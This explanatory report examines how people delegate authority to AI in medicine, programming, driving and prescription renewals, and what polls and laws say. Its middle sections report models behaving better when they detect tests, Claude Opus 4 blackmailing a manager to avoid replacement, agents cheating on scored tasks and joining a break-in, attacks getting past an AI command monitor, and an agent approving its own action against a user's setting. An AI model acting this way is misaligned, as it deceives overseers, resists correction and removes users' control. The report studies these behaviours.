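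Organisations can also reduce people's aversion to algorithms. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to do this and found a small effect overall, with a larger one for changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm. They recommend further study of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. That makes sense if people are rejecting a better forecast, but it could also weaken well-founded suspicion.

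People can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others, and both make decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI usually did better than people without it, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. So a hospital can't assume that adding a doctor to a good AI system will improve its decisions.

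### What has helped people notice errors

The most direct test of a remedy used almost the same design as the trial in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a green, amber or red light beside each recommendation. The light showed the average of three accuracy ratings of that recommendation, each from an AI model of a different family. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

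This is encouraging, although the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure. The remedy also relies on other AI models for part of the checking, so it should work well when one model makes a mistake that the others wouldn't. But if all of them had learned too little about old people who live alone, the light beside a dangerous discharge would be green.

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible for the outcome barely changed their accuracy in one experiment. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly divided 96 doctors into four groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten fictional patients and could change each diagnosis after seeing advice from GPT-5.2. Doctors told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Those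 told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, though this drop could have been due to chance.

The fourth group got reminders about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and 71.7% of their answers were right. Each group had only 24 doctors, so somebody should repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on it. Doctors can also score higher by accepting more good advice, so the result doesn't prove that they caught more of the AI's mistakes. The hospital could still try something similar by asking for a reason whenever a doctor and the system disagree, not just when the doctor overrules it.

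The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have doctors make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In the skin disease study, people deferred more if they saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no overall benefit from judging first among 70 American doctors. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who judged first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better.

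Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and their AI scored higher alone than the doctors did without it, so deferring to it usually helped. Their trial therefore provides little evidence about protection against bad advice. The AI also copied the doctors, which is a separate problem. When it saw a doctor's three suggested diagnoses before giving its own, all three appeared in its list in 48% of the cases the researchers sampled, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants independent opinions from a doctor and an AI has to keep each from seeing the other's diagnoses.

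Judging first also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before the AI influenced her, which is useful whether or not it improves the decision. With such a record, Everett and colleagues could count how often the AI's second opinion raised the doctor's score on final diagnoses and next steps (36% of cases) and how often it lowered it (8%). The hospital lost this kind of evidence when its doctors began reading the recommendation first.

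Explaining AI advice has helped less than many designers hoped. Besides the studies of skin disease and medical students, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Pictures explaining the advice did not remove the harm.

The deliberate errors in these trials measured doctors' attention but weren't meant to improve it. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Airports use a gentler version, in which software adds fake weapons to X-rays of luggage and then tells the screener they were fake. This idea has some laboratory support. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that people searched better for rare objects if they had short practice sessions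 in which the objects were common and they got feedback on their answers. Spotting an object in a picture is simpler than spotting a bad medical argument, so hospitals would have to test whether the method works for AI advice.

### An hour in a study and years in a job

Most of these trials lasted an hour or two, and up to half of the advice was wrong. A real system that made that many mistakes would probably not stay in use for long. Rare mistakes are harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If the same is true of checking AI advice, the trials may understate how often doctors would miss a very good system's errors.

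The trials also can't show how skills fade. Most of the doctors in them learned medicine before chatbots could advise them, so they had the skills that Bainbridge expected later generations to lack. The trials don't show what happens when experienced staff leave, a hospital stops paying for reviews, or a reviewer has approved the same kind of recommendation ten thousand times.

Checking an AI's work can quickly become unpleasant. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. This was a design workshop without a control group, but most people would probably find a whole working week of such checking worse.

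Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the problem to grow as AI systems carry out long series of actions and repeatedly ask for approval. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use such systems for a long time lose the skills they need to supervise them. They argue from other researchers' work and do not measure this decline directly. Long use could also improve oversight, since people may learn over several years where a system tends to fail. Dell'Acqua found little change in the effect of AI on accuracy between the first and second halves of his task, but the task took only an hour. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow similar hospitals for years, some with a particular safeguard and some without it.

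### Models that can recognise a test

An AI model's good behaviour in a test is evidence about how it would behave with more authority only if it would behave the same way outside the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could sort 1,000 records of AI use into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have become much more capable since then, so they can probably distinguish tests from real use better now.

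This ability matters because it sometimes changes what models do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that a manager planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the manager in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so something else about those runs may explain part of the difference.

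Schoen and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of cause and effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly or hide what it had done, and its rate of doing so in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the possibility of a test also came up more often in the trained model's written reasoning. By changing that reasoning, the researchers found that awareness of a test reduced secret rule-breaking. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

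A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be as hard to detect as the patient enemy in Sobel's game. But a model that can't reliably tell tests from real work, and often suspects that real work is a test, may behave well during real work too. Unannounced tests that resemble ordinary work can therefore be useful even if models recognise some of them.

### Cheating and seeking authority

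AI models differ widely in how often they cheat in safety tests. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It shows how often AI agents cheated on their tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the two Google models shows that models from one developer can behave very differently.

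These percentages come from scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so a hospital can't use them to work out how often a model would cheat in the hospital's own work. A low rate is good news, but it could be partly because the model is good at recognising tests. A high rate is easier to interpret, because a model that cheats in most runs is unreliable whatever the reason.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Agents that break rules to find out how to score well are not necessarily trying to gain lasting control over anything.

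To show that a model seeks authority, researchers would need to find it pursuing control across many different tasks, including tasks where this lowered its score or interfered with its instructions. The blackmail experiment is stronger evidence than cheating is, because the model acted to avoid being replaced. But the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to achieve its goals, so the experiment shows that a model can act this way under unusual pressure, but not that it usually seeks authority. Tests that find no such behaviour can't prove that a model doesn't seek authority, because it may have recognised that it was being tested.

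An AI system can also gain authority without seeking it. The hospital's admissions system gained control of beds because people kept giving it more to do. To learn whether this is happening, developers and their customers have to examine ordinary use, including how much people delegate to the system and how often they still say no to it.

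## AI systems in use, and what the public says it wants

Companies and public bodies have already given several AI systems more freedom and recorded what happened. In four well-documented cases, people decided to check the AI less or let it do more, partly because of its results. The cases differ in who made the decision, how good the evidence was, and how easily anyone could reverse the decision.

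| AI system | Who gave it more latitude | Main evidence | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Users, then Anthropic | The company's usage data and tests | Change a setting |
| AI support for reading mammograms in Sweden | Researchers and screening clinics | A randomised trial | Bring back the second radiologist, if there are enough |
| Doctronic's prescription renewals | A state office in Utah | Doctors' reviews, mostly reported by the company | Cancel the agreement |
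| Waymo's driverless cars | State regulators | Crash records from 270 million miles | Withdraw permission, as California did for freeways |

### Claude Code and the approval prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked the user to approve each of these actions, unless they had told it to stop asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work Claude does after each message.)

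Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise Claude, by watching it work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of supervision. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action when prompted, so experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't show that they correct Claude more overall. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen users, who may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

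Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this pattern.

In *SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real programming sessions, users rarely interrupted Claude Code (in at most 5.2% of turns) but often objected to or corrected its work (after about 46% of prompts). They were checking results, which works well for bad code because they can ask Claude to fix it, but works badly for an action such as deleting a customer database, where the objection comes too late.

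In August 2026 Anthropic stopped relying on the user's approval by default in new Claude Code sessions on several plans. An automated AI check now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own working environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argued that approval had become a habit, since users approved 97% of the requests. About 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

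Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, gave them programming work and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the AI check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught just six commands that the AI missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the AI check alone. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

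These are strong results, but Anthropic was measuring its own product and benefits when customers let Claude work for longer. In the test environment, the testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also found less serious unintended harm in real sessions that used the AI check. But it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and the users who chose each mode may have differed in other ways.

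Outside companies tested parts of the system. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude with malicious instructions hidden in material it read, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, 720 independent failures would put the attackers' success rate below about 0.4%. But the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario usually end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 attempts, and the limit rises to about 4%. Apollo Research designed attacks on the AI check, and 7% of them still got past it after Anthropic had made improvements. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary, Willison (2026) accepts that the AI check is better than constant clicking but wants more independent confirmation. He points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

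The experiment shows that people are bad at approving long series of commands, but they may be better at other kinds of supervision. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of the requests to approve single actions. Some of the plan rejections were surely about taste rather than danger, but people seem to pay more attention when they are asked less often and about something they care about. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI agents, recommends measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted mistakes. It argues that an agent has more autonomy than the official policy states if the reviewers' approval is a formality.

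The decision to let an AI check Claude Code's commands is easy to reverse today. Anyone can switch back to human approval with a keystroke, and a company can turn the AI check off for all its staff. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. However, it reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and a programmer who has not read a command for years may no longer recognise a dangerous one.

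A setting also protects users only if the product follows it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined several commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude sometimes approved an action itself when the user had selected "Needs approval". In the paper's example, it created an email draft without asking. This did no harm, but the user, who still had formal authority to approve the action, had lost that authority in practice without being told. In late October Anthropic began making the AI check the default in most of its other Claude apps too.

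### Mammograms and the skill to read them

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In a trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned half to this system and half to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the AI's scores and the places it had marked as suspicious.

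Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and using AI didn't cause more false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance.

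This is the best evidence in the four cases. The researchers compared the AI with the existing system, assigned women at random and followed them long enough to find cancers that screening had missed. A radiologist also looked at every image, so clinics gave up only part of their checking.

Reversing the change could still become hard. Radiologists' reading fell by 44% in the trial's interim results, according to the medical news site ecancer (2026). A clinic that had reduced its staff to match would need almost 80% more reading time to go back to the old system. Sweden could avoid this by continuing to have two radiologists read each image in a random sample without AI, which would also show whether they could still do this well.

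A study of colonoscopies suggests that this is worth checking. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish clinics began using it to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 2 to 10 percentage points.

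These 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the periods, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. In most trials AI has increased detection, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed. The doctors may also have lost skill, with AI only partly making up for it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly choose which clinics get AI, then test all the doctors without it.

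### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 to renew a prescription through an AI chatbot from Doctronic. State law normally reserves this job for licensed professionals, but a state programme lets officials waive rules for companies testing new technology. The chatbot covers about 190 drugs. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

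The contract reduces doctors' review in three stages, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of the decisions each month. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says that the first two stages apply separately to each group of medicines, which would make those stages last much longer.

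Reviewing a small number of renewals can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 contain none. By the third stage, doctors reviewing a random 5% to 10% of renewals would miss at least nine in ten of these mistakes. A patient who was harmed might complain, but would first have to connect the harm with the renewal.

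Utah's medical licensing board learned about the programme from the news, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In March, 11 of its members asked the state to stop the programme. Officials refused, partly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to KPCW's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026). That was a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it will not apply later because the programme is designed to end this review. Officials also said they could change or cancel the programme if it failed to meet safety benchmarks.

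The early results are mildly reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but had no robust evidence of benefits. The office's director thought the AI was too cautious, passing uncontroversial cases to doctors. Officials have removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

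Nonalgorithmic quotes data from KUER, a Utah radio station, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no harm to patients, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review its figures.

An AI's agreement with doctors is only partial evidence that it is safe. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, noted that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But if the AI and the reviewers see the same incomplete file, they can agree and all be wrong. Some drugs on the list need regular blood tests, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the system can see the results. The comparison also leaves out the judgement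 of a family doctor, who might notice at an appointment that a patient's health has changed.

Utah could cancel the agreement fairly easily now, because few people use the service and they could go back to their doctors. But the scheme is growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah had four such pilots by October and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. In its slides, the state also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says she thinks most of Doctronic's drugs are low-risk but warns of scope creep. If clinics come to rely on these services and stop paying staff to handle renewals, cancelling the services will leave some patients without their medicines.

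### Waymo and the California freeways

Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, according to Waymo's own analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Outsiders can check this analysis more easily than a company's private test of its software, because crashes leave police reports and insurance claims.

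On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to operate on city streets.

The 82% figure is an average over all the cars' driving, most of it in cities, so it doesn't show that California was wrong. A car can drive very well on ordinary streets and still mishandle a closed freeway. The cars have also driven too little for us to conclude much about the worst accidents. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary driving would produce only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Danielsson's warning about promotion to harder work applies here, although freeways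 are harder for these cars only in some respects.

California could act quickly because police officers saw the failure happen and regulators didn't need Waymo's permission to respond. It also helped that regulators could withdraw one part of Waymo's authority and leave the rest, and that passengers who wanted to use a freeway could still take a taxi or drive themselves. The hospital's board had none of these advantages, since the harm was hard to see and the board had no other way to run admissions.

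The ban therefore shows that a good record does not always protect an AI system from losing authority. But it came when driverless cars were a small part of California's traffic. If most people gave up their cars and many never learned to drive, such a ban would strand them, and regulators would hesitate much longer. Faults can also affect the whole fleet at once. By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

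### Conversations that people rated highly

In these four cases, someone could compare the AI's work with a result, such as a cancer or a crash. When people ask a chatbot for personal advice, often nobody can tell afterwards whether the advice was good. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used an AI model to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that might weaken a person's judgement. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that other people were persecuting them. In others, it passed moral judgement on a user's partner, or wrote a whole message to the partner for the user to send.

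About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs about reality, and other kinds of severe risk were rarer. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even this low rate affects many of them. The problem had also become more common over the previous year, though the researchers could not establish why.

Users rated these conversations higher than others, except where they had apparently acted on Claude's moral judgements or sent the messages it wrote. They rated those conversations lower than usual, and some expressed regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

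The researchers measured only a risk of harm, and saw only what people typed. They don't know what most users did later, or whether they would have made better decisions alone. Even so, the ratings show that users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a chatbot serves them well. A company that trained its AI to earn high ratings could unintentionally teach it to weaken people's judgement.

### What people tell pollsters

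Most Americans say they don't want AI in charge. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a November 2026 Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 adults. About 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo stresses that the poll described futures AI companies present as successes, so respondents weren't just rejecting disaster.

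Answers to questions about distant futures depend heavily on wording. In the same poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, whereas CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, criticised an earlier Blue Rose survey for emphasising its most alarming results. That survey had also found Americans almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about AI.

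But surveys about specific decisions give similar answers, which makes the opposition to AI authority more believable. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Roughly half said it should have no part in these decisions. In a YouGov poll (2026), 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions.

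People in some other countries are more willing. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* asked people in 11 countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. Support was 51% among Europeans overall, 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of people in Britain and 60% in the United States were against. The survey predates ChatGPT, and few people had used a capable AI system by then. Some who said yes may have been expressing a low opinion of their politicians.

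Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). They found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Being willing to trust AI is a weaker commitment than being willing to obey it, but the gap suggests that American polls are a poor guide to world opinion.

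Young Americans are also more open to the idea than Americans in general. Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) reports a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. The survey also found that 35% supported letting AI control the world's largest militaries to reduce war casualties, while 56% opposed it. Mentioning casualties probably raised support, since people who want fewer deaths may have been reluctant to say no.

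### Why people use AI they wouldn't put in charge

Many Americans who distrust AI use it anyway. In a March survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51% said they used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of those who used AI every day said they were worried about it.

One reason is that pollsters ask about giving AI authority, while people mostly use it day to day for help. A person can, without contradiction, ask a chatbot to improve a job application and object to a chatbot deciding who gets the job. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, far more than would let it decide alone. But the difference between helping and deciding depends on how carefully someone checks the AI's output. Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of employees who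 used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

People also use AI for reasons unrelated to trust. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, says people adopt it because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Among employed adults, 31% said their job required it. An employee may also feel she has little choice if her colleagues use AI to finish their reports in half the time.

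Someone else often makes the choice, too. Claude Code's users didn't choose its new default, and the women in the Swedish trial didn't design the screening system. Utah's medical board, which exists to protect patients, heard about the prescription service after it had started. When a hospital or an employer adopts AI, the people the AI makes decisions about may not know. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, which suggests that many people would like the chance to object but don't expect to get it.

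These findings mean that the second step of the claim, that good performance leads people to trust an AI system and therefore delegate more to it, needs revising. This seems to have happened among Claude Code's users, but it did not happen among the wider public. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, but the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. Over the same period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Both parties had the same AI systems, so the systems' performance can't explain why confidence moved in opposite directions.

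An AI system can therefore gain authority over people who never trusted it, as long as it is useful to them or to whoever makes decisions about them. This makes public distrust a weaker protection than one might expect from the polls. Voters who oppose government by AI could probably stop a politician who proposed it openly, but most of the changes in these four cases were too small and technical to appear on a ballot, and none required anyone to say that AI should make the major decisions.

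## Which safeguards exist for AI and how well the old ones fit

Several governments have passed AI laws, and AI companies have made safety promises. Most of these laws and promises cover the company that develops a model. The older safeguards, such as the Bank of England's inflation target or a patient's right to refuse an operation, limit what someone may decide. The hospital's admissions system became unchecked because of what the hospital let it do, so a more careful developer might not have prevented that.

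### Rules for the companies that build AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. Large developers must publish how they manage serious risks, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, gives them 72 hours to report, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

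Legislators wrote these laws mainly with disasters in mind. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The admissions system harmed old people one at a time over several years, so its developer would probably have had nothing to report.

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face to the Commission's AI Office. Recent assessments suggest that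 American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly this month. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research protects the kind of testing in which the break-in happened, so the first cases may show how effective these powers are.

### A duty to keep people in charge

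The EU's AI Act regulates AI in work it classes as high-risk, such as deciding how urgently emergency patients need care. Suppliers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority.

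This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The hospital could probably have met most of this duty even in the sixth year, because its doctors could overrule the system and its board could switch it off. The Act doesn't require a hospital to count how often doctors overrule a system, or to employ enough people to manage without it. A regulator could argue that doctors who had never run admissions lacked the competence to oversee the system. Otherwise, the duty protects the hospital's formal right to overrule the system or switch it off better than its practical ability to do so.

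The table compares each older safeguard with the closest rule or practice for AI.

| Older safeguard | Closest AI rule or practice | Legal force | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow goal | EU suppliers must state a high-risk system's purpose | Binding from December 2027 | The system's use | The supplier writes the purpose |
| Public override | EU overseers must be able to stop a high-risk system | Binding from December 2027 | The system's use | Nobody has to keep a replacement ready |
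| Expiry | Some EU safety certificates lapse after four or five years | Binding once the high-risk rules start | The product | The customer's delegation doesn't lapse |
| Separated functions | Outside auditors and assessors at AI companies | Mostly voluntary | The developer | The company chooses them |
| Consent | EU limits on fully automated decisions | Binding since 2018 | The decision | Wide exceptions |
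| Permission before use | Approval of some medical software | Binding | The product | General-purpose models need no approval |
| Independent checks of results | Yearly audits in Illinois | Binding from 2028 | The developer | Auditors don't follow the hospital's patients |

A stated purpose works reasonably well as a safeguard for a system that only handles admissions, but less well for a general-purpose model, because a hospital that buys one to write letters can start asking it about admissions the next day. Expiry dates are also weak. Many software contracts renew automatically, and a supplier that renews a safety certificate has to show that its product still meets the rules, not that the hospital should still delegate to it.

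European data protection law gives people some protection against decisions that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. A hospital can't necessarily avoid the law by having a doctor click "approve". In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when choosing whether to lend. But a country can authorise automated decisions by law, with safeguards. The protection is usually a right to have a person review the decision, though that person may have less information about the case than the system had.

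Whether a product needs permission before use depends on how its supplier describes it. Under American law since 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets them review the basis for its advice. The exemption depends on what the software is meant to do, so it may still apply when busy doctors stop reviewing that basis.

### Stopping a model that many people use

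Governments can also act against a whole model. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The government later lifted the restriction.

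This shows that a government can override an AI company. But the government meant to restrict only some users, and all of them lost access. A hospital that ran its admissions on Fable 5 would have lost its system for reasons unrelated to its patients. Once many hospitals depend on one model, a government will be much more reluctant to stop it, even with a good reason. The power to override a model is therefore more useful if its users can manage without the model for a few weeks.

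### Auditors and assessors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

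The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to have" an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still publish nothing for years.

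Some outside assessors already work inside AI companies. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

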